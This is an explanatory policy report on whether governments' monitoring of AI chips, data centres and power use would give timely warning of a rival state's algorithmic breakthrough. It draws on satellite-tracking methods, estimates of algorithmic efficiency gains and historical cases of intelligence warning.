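# Whether compute monitoring would give timely warning of an algorithmic breakthrough in AI

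## What compute monitoring observes and what it misses

Compute monitoring means tracking chips, data centres, electricity use and workloads to infer what artificial intelligence (AI) a company or state is developing. "Compute" refers to both the hardware used for AI and the work that hardware does. A government might want such monitoring to learn how far a rival has advanced, or to check that the rival is keeping to an agreement. Both uses rely on the size of the equipment, since the most advanced AI needs large buildings full of specialised chips and enough electricity to run them.

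Suppose two rival states each own one data centre, with the same number of the same chips. Researchers in one state find a method that makes their chips ten times as productive, so a ten-month job now takes one month. An observer who counts buildings, cooling fans and megawatts sees two equal rivals both before and after the discovery. Strategic warning is notice of a coming threat early enough for a government to change its policy or posture. Whether the observer still gets it depends on what the state that made the discovery must still do to turn it into a working system, and how much of that work is visible from outside.

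### What developers use compute for

Developers measure the work behind an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. xAI's model Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion (5 × 10²⁶) of them, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro some 400,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that produces much of the public evidence on data centres. Analysts give the size of a site in megawatts (MW) or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, as Scher and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

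Training is the computation that produces a model. Before training, researchers try out ideas in experiments, usually at smaller scale, and keep the ideas that work. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

Most spending on research compute goes to exploratory work, which public discussion tends to overlook. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. From the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, they derive shares of 23 per cent for MiniMax and 12 per cent for Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account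 for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

### The case for watching compute

Compute is physical, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and take up almost no space. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) bases the case for governing AI through compute on four properties: outsiders can detect it, they can quantify it, suppliers can withhold it, and its supply chain runs through very few firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that compute is necessary, since the amount used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

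Compute is useful to a government that wants warning because it is necessary, detectable and countable. Together, these properties let the government estimate an upper limit on what a rival can do. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and Denain and Wu assume that comparable chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of that peak. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would need between five and a half and thirteen months to match the operations used to train Grok 4. An observer who knows how many chips the site has and when they started can therefore rule out a finished run of that size there until enough time has passed.

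Inferring capability from operations is less reliable. It works only if the observer knows how much compute a given capability requires and the rival needs about the same amount.

### From chip order to deployed model

Compute monitoring starts with chips, which depend on a handful of suppliers. ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing the owner does not always reveal where the chips are. Component supplies can also be used to forecast chip production. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten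 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, because 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, which many existing data centres could supply. Epoch AI's working assumption is that chips are in use one quarter after they are sold.

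Construction takes the longest and shows the most. Analysts recognise an AI data centre from above by its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its substation, and they date the work from successive images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how they get from a photograph to a number of chips:

1. They count the cooling units and measure the fans, which gives the heat the site can shed.
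2. They divide by an overhead factor to get the power of the computing equipment.
3. They divide again by the power each chip needs, servers and networking included. The type of chip is often a guess from what the owner is known to have bought.

The first step gave an estimate of 210.5 MW of cooling capacity for a Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Some errors have been larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW), which is implausible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

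Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* illustrates how closely a private institute can follow a rival's construction. It records a campus in Inner Mongolia, China, where land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, twenty months later. The analysts inferred this from the finished structure and the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images. Water vapour above the towers in March 2026 suggested that the building was still running. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with 170 MW of computing equipment and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents.

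Twenty months is a fairly typical time to build a large data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning for most data centres. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large projects in Epoch AI's database, and Epoch AI's overview *AI data centers* (November 2026) reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI's Colossus in Memphis is the outlier, at 122 days according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A finished roof is a useful marker late in construction. Epoch AI allows 150 days by default between that point and first operation, and low-resolution satellites can image a site roughly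 every three days, cloud permitting. Official announcements are a poorer guide. The Federation of American Scientists found that the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, declared the steel structures complete in April 2025, although images from that month showed parts of the foundations still missing.

An observer who relies on utility announcements may date the start of a site's operations too late, because a developer with its own generators need not wait for the grid. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published an annotated satellite image that marked a future 150 MW substation beside Colossus. By May 2025 the utility was supplying the site with 150 MW, 142 MW of it through the new substation, and expected to deliver another 150 MW that autumn. Meanwhile, xAI had brought in gas turbines. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, although according to the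 Federation the permits covered 15.

The training run comes next and is much shorter. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, which developers would reach in about 2027 on the present trend. Longer runs would not make economic sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. During a run, an outsider can observe little beyond spinning fans, rising vapour and parked cars, which would look the same at a building that serves chatbot users. The Federation of American Scientists therefore considers satellite images well suited to tracking construction but poorly suited to tracking activity afterwards.

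A commercial model becomes visible once it is deployed, because anyone can then test it. Epoch AI notes that developers often wait weeks or months after training ends to announce a model. A state that trains a model for its own military or intelligence services has no reason to announce it.

If a rival has to build a data centre from scratch, outsiders can see the construction for a year or more. A rival that already has one only needs to run some experiments, train the model, which takes months at most, and deploy it, possibly in secret.

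### What an observer can learn without consent

Some channels work even if the state being monitored is unwilling, while others need permission from that state or another party. The table draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten's taxonomy and the UN board's brief.

| Channel | What an observer can learn | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, construction dates, cooling, rough capacity, signs of operation | Nothing from the monitored state |
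| Aircraft and drones | The same in finer detail, from oblique angles | Access to the airspace |
| Chip production and sales records | Who bought how many chips | Cooperation from manufacturers and sellers |
| Electricity records | Size of the load and how steady it is through day and night | Cooperation from the utility |
| Human sources and signals intelligence | Hidden sites; with good access, also methods and results | A source or an intercept in the right place |
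| Declarations, audits and inspections | Stated purpose of a site, size of planned training runs | Consent |
| On-site meters and logs kept by the chips | Type of workload, amount of computation | Consent, and hardware that both sides trust |

The unilateral channels are good at establishing that a large data centre exists. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, though deliberate concealment would make that harder. Public coverage is still incomplete. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent. Intelligence agencies presumably have better coverage, but no public source gives a figure.

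Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not identify the models in it, and that most data centres also host work unrelated to AI. Even the user can be hard to identify. In Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites, Colossus 1 is owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) but used by its competitor Anthropic, and the terms of such rentals are often secret. A large national stock of chips also does not imply a large effort at the frontier, since most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other things, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

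This gap would narrow if those being monitored consented. The UN board describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and cloud companies check the notification before they grant access to large-scale compute. Power meters could supplement these notifications. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows in simulation that readings from an on-site meter can be used to distinguish training from inference. Chips with built-in verification could provide more evidence, but the experts the UN board consulted disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on them. The most optimistic estimated that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it could not be done.

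Simpler cooperative monitoring still cannot distinguish between the two rivals in the opening example. The UN board notes that retrofitted power and bandwidth meters cannot verify what is being computed. Meters might register a training run in both data centres without showing that one was yielding ten times as much as the other.

### Three routes that the count may miss

Better algorithms are the most direct way to increase capability without more compute. Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability or raises the capability a given amount of compute yields. It is continuous, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that it cuts development costs about threefold a year. Its example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built on a series of efficiency techniques to release R1, a model that matched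 OpenAI's o1 for what Epoch AI presumes was a fraction of the development cost. An algorithmic breakthrough would be a single gain far above the usual rate.

With a tenfold algorithmic gain, the site with 100,000 H100s, which needed five and a half to thirteen months for a run on the scale of Grok 4, would reach the same result in 17 to 39 days. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger campus has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. If only Huawei had a method ten times as productive, the campus could do about 70 per cent as much work as Colossus 2, and it would look the same in satellite images as it does now.

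The second route is inference scaling, in which a developer can get better results from a model without a new training run by using more computation on each task. This can be done with chips that are already installed and busy, if their owner reassigns them from ordinary customers to a few hard problems. The building would look the same in overhead images for either use.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems find and test improvements to AI, would work largely through experiments and inference. Experiments already use much of the research compute at the developers Denain and Wu examined. If AI systems took over planning and running them, the work would still happen in buildings that outsiders had already catalogued. Automation could also bring gains of the first kind sooner.

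Advocates of monitoring reply that all of these routes still require compute. Researchers need chips to find and confirm a better algorithm, heavy inference occupies chips while it runs, and automated researchers need chips for both research and inference. But an outside observer has something to look for only if the amounts are large compared with the compute the rival already owns and openly uses for other work.

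## What makes a warning early enough

An observer who knows what to look for must still spot it in time and then convince someone with the power to act. Intelligence services have studied both problems since the Second World War, mostly in cases of surprise attack. Most of what they learned also applies to technology.

### Warning, forecasting and late detection

Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, classifies warnings in *Warning Intelligence* by what the recipient can still do. Tactical warning comes when an attack is under way or can no longer be called off, so it is useful mainly to military commanders. Strategic warning leaves political leaders time for countermeasures, which may prevent the conflict. A country can have one without the other. Japan watched Soviet forces gather in the Far East for seven months in 1944 and 1945, and correctly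 judged that they would be ready to attack Manchuria at any time after 1 August. Yet the Japanese army there had no immediate notice of the attack on the night of 8 August, according to Grabo's article *Strategic Warning*.

A warning differs from a forecast, which need not rest on any sign that the event has begun, and from detection after the fact, which comes when the rival already has the capability. The United States forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb and later detected it, but had no strategic warning of it. American leaders had long expected other countries to build a bomb, and Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, said that this "was to be expected". But the test of 29 August 1949 came years earlier than intelligence estimates had suggested (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*).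 A specially equipped American aircraft picked up the radiation five days after the explosion, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Explosion in the USSR*.

A warning also needs a recipient. Grabo treats it as an axiom that a warning is useless until it has reached a decision-maker and convinced him. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, likewise describes warning and response as a single process. That process can break down. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 as a shock to American policymakers but not to most AI researchers, who had followed China's progress in publications and patents. They blame the surprise partly on how rarely officials talked to those researchers.

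### The warning margin

The warning margin is a way to put a number on "early enough". It is the time from the first reliable signal to the capability, minus the time a government needs to respond:

**Warning margin = (date of capability − date of first reliable signal) − (time to assess + time to decide + time to act)**

- The date of capability is the day the rival can first use what it has developed, which may be long before any announcement.
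- The first reliable signal is the first evidence strong enough to justify starting the response. Weaker hints may come earlier, but the clock does not start until someone can act on them.
- Assessment is the work of finding out what the signal means.
- Decision covers the time leaders take to believe the assessment and agree on a response.
- Action runs from the order until the response takes effect.

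Suppose a signal arrives ten months before a rival has a new capability. Analysts need one month to assess it, leaders need four to decide, and the response takes a year to carry out. The margin is minus seven months, so the rival has the capability for seven months before the government's response is in place. The warning still helps, because without it the gap would have been seventeen months. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues for the same reason that warnings fall on a spectrum between full success and complete failure.

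Better evidence usually takes time to gather. In a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling says one cause of surprise is that people hold back until they are certain the moment has come, when it is usually too late to act.

Waiting may not bring certainty either. Grabo found that evidence often thins out just before an attack, because large troop movements are visible weeks or months ahead but the last steps, such as staff conferences and final orders, are easy to hide. Similarly, the construction of a data centre is visible for a year or more, but very little of the training run that follows can be seen. Attacks also often start later than planned. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a planned start date, of which about 44 per cent began late and 5 per cent began early. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple,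 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that military planners should not count on a signal that leaves no doubt.

Grabo notes that a correct warning may also seem "almost too early" if the rival is preparing slowly for a distant contingency. Leaders then turn to more urgent business and may be unprepared when the threat arrives.

### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a government believes that there is a 5 per cent chance of a rival making an algorithmic breakthrough in any given year. Its monitoring system raises an alarm in 80 per cent of the years with a breakthrough and, mistakenly, in 10 per cent of the years without one. These figures are invented, but they describe a fairly good system. Out of 1,000 such years:

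- 50 have a breakthrough, and the system raises an alarm in 40 of them.
- 950 have no breakthrough, and the system raises an alarm in 95 of them.

That makes 135 alarms, of which 40 are real, so any one alarm has about a 30 per cent chance of being real. This is six times the probability of a breakthrough before the alarm, but the alarm is still probably false.

Breakthroughs are rare in this example, so the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. A system that caught every breakthrough but still gave false alarms in 10 per cent of the other years would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from 30 to 34 per cent. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent, with detection still at 80 per cent, would raise it to 81 per cent. With the original system, a second alarm from an independent source would raise it to about 77 per cent. The second source has to be independent, since two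 analysts who study the same satellite image can make the same mistake. Waiting for the second alarm also reduces the warning margin.

The American system that detected the Soviet test had a much worse record. According to the National Security Archive, the alert in September 1949 was its 112th, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The alert was useful because the government could check it. Aircraft collected more air samples, laboratories analysed the debris, and American officials consulted the British in secret. A government that suspected an algorithmic breakthrough would need an equally quick way to check.

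Whether a 30 per cent chance is enough to act on depends on the losses the action would cause and the losses it could prevent. If the action would cause the same loss whether or not the alarm is real, it is worth taking when the loss it would prevent is more than about 3.4 times as large. Extra security checks on important networks could easily pass that test. An attack on the rival's data centres could start a war, and there would be a 70 per cent chance that the alarm was false.

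*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies this kind of reasoning to an analyst's decision to issue a warning. Its model weighs false alarms against missed attacks and includes the lead time a response needs. The paper's main example is Pearl Harbor, where each possible attack seemed fairly unlikely but would have severe consequences. The Japanese fleet had stopped using its radios, and the Americans misinterpreted this highly informative silence. In the invented example, a year without an alarm lowers the chance of a breakthrough from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The lower figure would be falsely reassuring if the rival had gone quiet on purpose, for instance by no longer publishing its AI research.

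### What false alarms do to trust

With the same system, there is about a one-in-three chance that the first three alarms are all false. The fourth alarm is as likely to be real as the first, provided nothing else has changed, but a leader who has seen three false alarms may take it less seriously.

The German attack in the West in May 1940, as Grabo recounts it, is an extreme case. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counter-intelligence, told the Dutch military attaché nearly every date Hitler chose for the attack, which Hitler is said to have postponed 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May, but the Dutch did not put their forces on alert. For at least a year before the North Korean invasion of June 1950, American intelligence had received about one report a month that named a date for an attack. The report for June got no more attention than the others.

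A correct warning can also lose credibility. In October 1969 American analysts saw North Vietnamese troops moving towards the Plain of Jars in Laos and forecast a major offensive. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to question it, though the analysts themselves still believed it. They renewed it in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February. Oster's earlier warnings had been accurate too, since Hitler had planned to attack on those dates. A source inside an AI laboratory could lose credibility in the same way by correctly reporting a planned training run that the laboratory then postponed.

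### Why leaders miss or ignore warnings

The best-known explanation of such failures comes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whose *Pearl Harbor* distinguishes signals, the clues that point to the real danger, from noise, the mass of information that points elsewhere. In 1941 several American agencies held some of the clues, but bureaucracy delayed some, secrecy kept others from the people who needed them, and nobody put them all together. Other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

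In a 1978 article, the political scientist Richard Betts put most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Wohlstetter's account might suggest better sorting of information as the remedy, but Betts disagreed. He supports his view in *Surprise Attack* with mid-twentieth-century cases, including the Korean War and three Arab–Israeli conflicts. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 also fits. In the months before it, American intelligence correctly predicted the invasion and its likely timing, and the government published much of the evidence. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that the policy response still fell short of the warning.

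If Betts is right, better monitoring of a rival's compute would improve only part of the process. He is also sceptical of the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, because they solve one problem and create another. In the invented example, for instance, analysts afraid of missing a breakthrough might start to raise the alarm on weaker evidence. If they then caught 95 per cent of breakthroughs but gave false alarms in 30 per cent of the other years, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 30 per cent to 14 per cent.

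Langan Riekhof and Lin nevertheless recommend a devil's advocate, though one who challenges policymakers rather than analysts. They argue that this would, at a minimum, encourage governments to prepare contingency plans. That seems a reasonable answer to at least part of Betts's objection, because an existing plan can save time even if leaders are slow to believe the warning.

### How long governments have taken to respond

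The Soviet atomic test provides dates for every term in the formula. The aircraft picked up radiation on 3 September 1949. On 9 September the director of central intelligence told President Truman of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific but was uncertain of the cause, according to *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019). The administration took nearly two weeks to confirm that the cause was a bomb, according to *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia’s First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019). Truman announced the news on 23 September, 20 days after the first reading.

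The policy response took much longer. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, partly because of the Soviet test, and the United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952. The government took about three weeks to assess the signal, four months to decide and almost three years to act. Since the first signal came five days after the test, the warning margin for this response was about minus 38 months. The United States could tolerate this delay because it already had atomic bombs.

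The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch was public, so the American government had little to assess, but it still took about four months to set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, in February 1958. This was only the start of the response, since a new research agency needs years to produce results.

Governments can respond much faster if they already have the means. American analysts discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba on 15 October 1962, and President Kennedy could announce a naval blockade seven days later because the navy already had the ships.

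These are three famous cases from one country, and in each the president treated the matter as urgent, so they probably show governments acting at close to their fastest. Leaders also knew that the event had happened, whereas an alarm with a 30 per cent chance of being real would leave much more room for argument.

### How the intended response changes the margin

If the threat is an AI system that is very good at breaking into computers, an obvious response is to patch networks by installing software updates that fix known flaws. Much of this work is worth doing anyway, so a government can start on a weak signal, and each patched system helps before the rest are finished. But the systems have many owners, and some, such as those that control industrial plants, are hard to update without stopping work. The warning has to leave enough time to patch the slowest system that the government cannot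 leave exposed.

Negotiation takes less equipment, but a government cannot speed it up alone. In the Cuban crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, 13 days after their discovery. American aircraft could photograph the missile sites and check that the missiles had gone. A deal about a new algorithm would be harder to check, and the rival would have less reason to make one once it had the capability. Governments could also settle some terms before any alarm, as in the reciprocal-warning agreement that Mark Daley proposed.

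Building a rival capability needs the longest notice. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the American bombs of August 1945, even though it had started work earlier and had spies in the American programme. A government that wanted to match an algorithmic breakthrough would have to discover or steal the method, since an alarm would not reveal it. It might also need more compute, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build. At that pace, a signal six months ahead would come at least a year too late to build a new one, though it could still leave time to patch the most important networks.

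## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability requires

A government can use what it sees of a rival's compute only if it knows how much compute the capability it fears would take. Better methods lower that amount every year, so a figure that was right when officials wrote it into a monitoring plan soon becomes too high. Researchers have measured how fast the amount falls many times, and their estimates still differ by more than a factor of ten.

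### How researchers measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If developers needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score last year and need a quarter of that now, efficiency has risen fourfold. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers savings in training or inference compute, but most published estimates cover only training. Gains from better data count too, and Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data may even account for most of the gains.

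The simplest way to estimate how fast the required compute falls is to pick a benchmark score and list the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted through those models gives the annual fall. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so many of these lines run through only a few points and can give absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models would imply that the required compute falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

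For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues used a statistical model. They put the results of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) onto a single scale of capability, and assumed that:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share the same methods and data. Enough information was available for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

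The estimate of k is the weak point. Taken separately, the three Llama families give rates of 4×, 5× and 20× a year, and the range widens to between 1× and 50× when the statistical uncertainty in each is included. Ho and colleagues distrust the 20× figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

The usual historical estimate is that the compute a capability requires falls by a factor of about 3 a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), also led by Anson Ho, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches the same figure from the price of running models. The price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and a factor of about 3 remained after the researchers adjusted for competition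 and cheaper hardware.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for international limits on AI development. The paper fits lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at several capability levels.

In the February 2026 essay, Ho raised his best guess to 10 times a year for all stages of training. Another newer estimate, from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is only 1.6 times a year, with data and model size held fixed.

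| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Progress at fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 (recalculated later) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3 times | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1–50 |
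| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 times (median) or about 60 (weighted mean) | 2–200, around an overall guess of 20 |

These estimates are less independent than they look, since Ho led or wrote three of the six and Gundlach two.

The estimates differ partly because of what they include. The historical estimate ends in 2023, when developers had not yet begun training models to reason at length before answering. MIRI's estimate includes these models and uses their scores at the highest reasoning effort, but it leaves out the extra compute they use for each answer, which makes recent models look more efficient than they are.

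MIRI's result also depends heavily on the averaging method. The rates at individual capability levels range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Their median is 16, while the figure of 60 is a mean with weights that the author chose by judgement. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and got a weighted mean of 44, with the median unchanged. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable. He forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, close to the author's forecast of 20-fold. The median seems the safer of MIRI's two figures because a single unusual model hardly changes it.

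A single dataset can produce almost the whole range of estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or by a factor of about 3.5 a year. But the compute that major developers needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold, or by a factor of at least 6 a year. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or by a factor of at least 60 a year.

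*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) still finds that estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude. This is the largest uncertainty in his model of whether automated AI research would accelerate. A government that had to choose today could reasonably plan for the compute a capability requires to fall 10-fold a year, and check that its plans would also work at 3-fold and 60-fold.

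### Catching up with a known capability and reaching a new one

The higher estimates describe catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone has first reached it. Progress at the frontier is how much improved methods help the leading developers do something no model has done before, and it is harder to measure. Measuring it directly would require knowing how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time.

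Followers have the advantage of knowing that the capability is possible, and they may learn how the leader achieved it. They can also use the leader's model to produce training data for a smaller one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took about 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but does not by itself produce capabilities beyond the original model's.

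It is unclear how much of the measured progress depends on distillation. Ho and colleagues' main estimate, which left out known distilled models, was a factor of 6 a year, and including them lowered it to 5. But developers do not always disclose using distillation, so the main estimate may still include some distilled models.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. This makes monitoring more useful, since a rival with much less compute would probably struggle to take the lead. But the figure is an average over the past few years, when no developer had a large and lasting secret advantage in method, and a breakthrough would be an exception to it.

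A government has a much better chance of a warning when a rival is catching up than when the rival reaches a capability first. If the rival is catching up, the leader's model already has the capability, and the leader knows roughly how much compute it took. Analysts can start from that figure and lower it over time as algorithms improve. If the rival gets there first, nobody outside its laboratory has a figure to start from.

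### How fast a monitoring threshold goes out of date

Suppose a government watches for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP because a capability it worries about takes that much today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

**compute needed = 10²⁶ / gᵗ**

The table shows what this means after two years, assuming a 100-day run on H100 chips that achieve a quarter of their peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 1.2 kilowatts of power per chip. Today's run would take about 46,000 chips and 56 MW. The last column gives the time until the run would need only 10 MW, roughly the size above which satellites reliably detect a data centre.

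| Annual fall | Compute needed after two years | H100s for a 100-day run | Power | Time until the run needs under 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,100 | 6 MW | 19 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,300 | 1.5 MW | 11 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 460 | 0.6 MW | 9 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 180 | 0.2 MW | 7 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 13 | 0.02 MW | 5 months |

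Even if algorithmic progress cut the compute required by only a factor of 3 a year, a government that still watched only for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss a run that needed a ninth as much. It could lower the threshold, but by then the chips would fit into a building that satellites might overlook. At a factor of 60 a year, they would fit into a small server room. A developer could use even fewer chips by letting the run take longer than 100 days.

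For catch-up, the last column also roughly indicates warning time. If the government learns promptly of the first model with the capability, it has that many months before others can repeat the work undetected. Nineteen months may be enough to patch most important networks. Five months would be tight for systems that are hard to update, and neither is likely to be enough to plan and build a large data centre.

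### Steady progress and breakthroughs

If algorithmic progress is steady, a government can lower its compute threshold on a schedule. The government will get the rate somewhat wrong. If it assumes that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year when the true factor is 10, the threshold will be 11 times too high after two years. If it assumes a factor of 60 when the true factor is 3, the threshold will be 400 times too low after two years, and inspectors will have to examine many harmless runs. But these errors build up gradually, and analysts can correct them each year by checking how much compute newly published models used.

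If a rival suddenly finds a method that is ten times as efficient, the compute threshold is ten times too high from that day, and the schedule for lowering it stays the same because nobody outside knows of the method. A tenfold gain equals about 25 months of ordinary progress if efficiency normally triples each year, 12 months if it grows tenfold and seven months if it grows 60-fold. Ordinary progress is therefore the bigger problem for monitoring if the higher estimates are right, while at the lower ones a breakthrough could undo two years of planning.

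A government can also leave a safety margin by setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute that present methods require. That would cover a breakthrough that cut the required compute tenfold, but not one that cut it thirtyfold, and inspectors would have to monitor runs of about 4,600 chips as well as those of 46,000.

Some single innovations bring large gains. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small language models with and without various innovations and found that most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold. When they extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other, by far the larger, was the switch to the Transformer,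 the design behind today's language models. Much of the Transformer's advantage appeared only gradually, as developers used more compute.

More recently, Epoch AI estimates, early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Its overview *AI software progress* compares this gain with the improvement from the Transformer. A smooth annual average can therefore include occasional jumps as large as tenfold.

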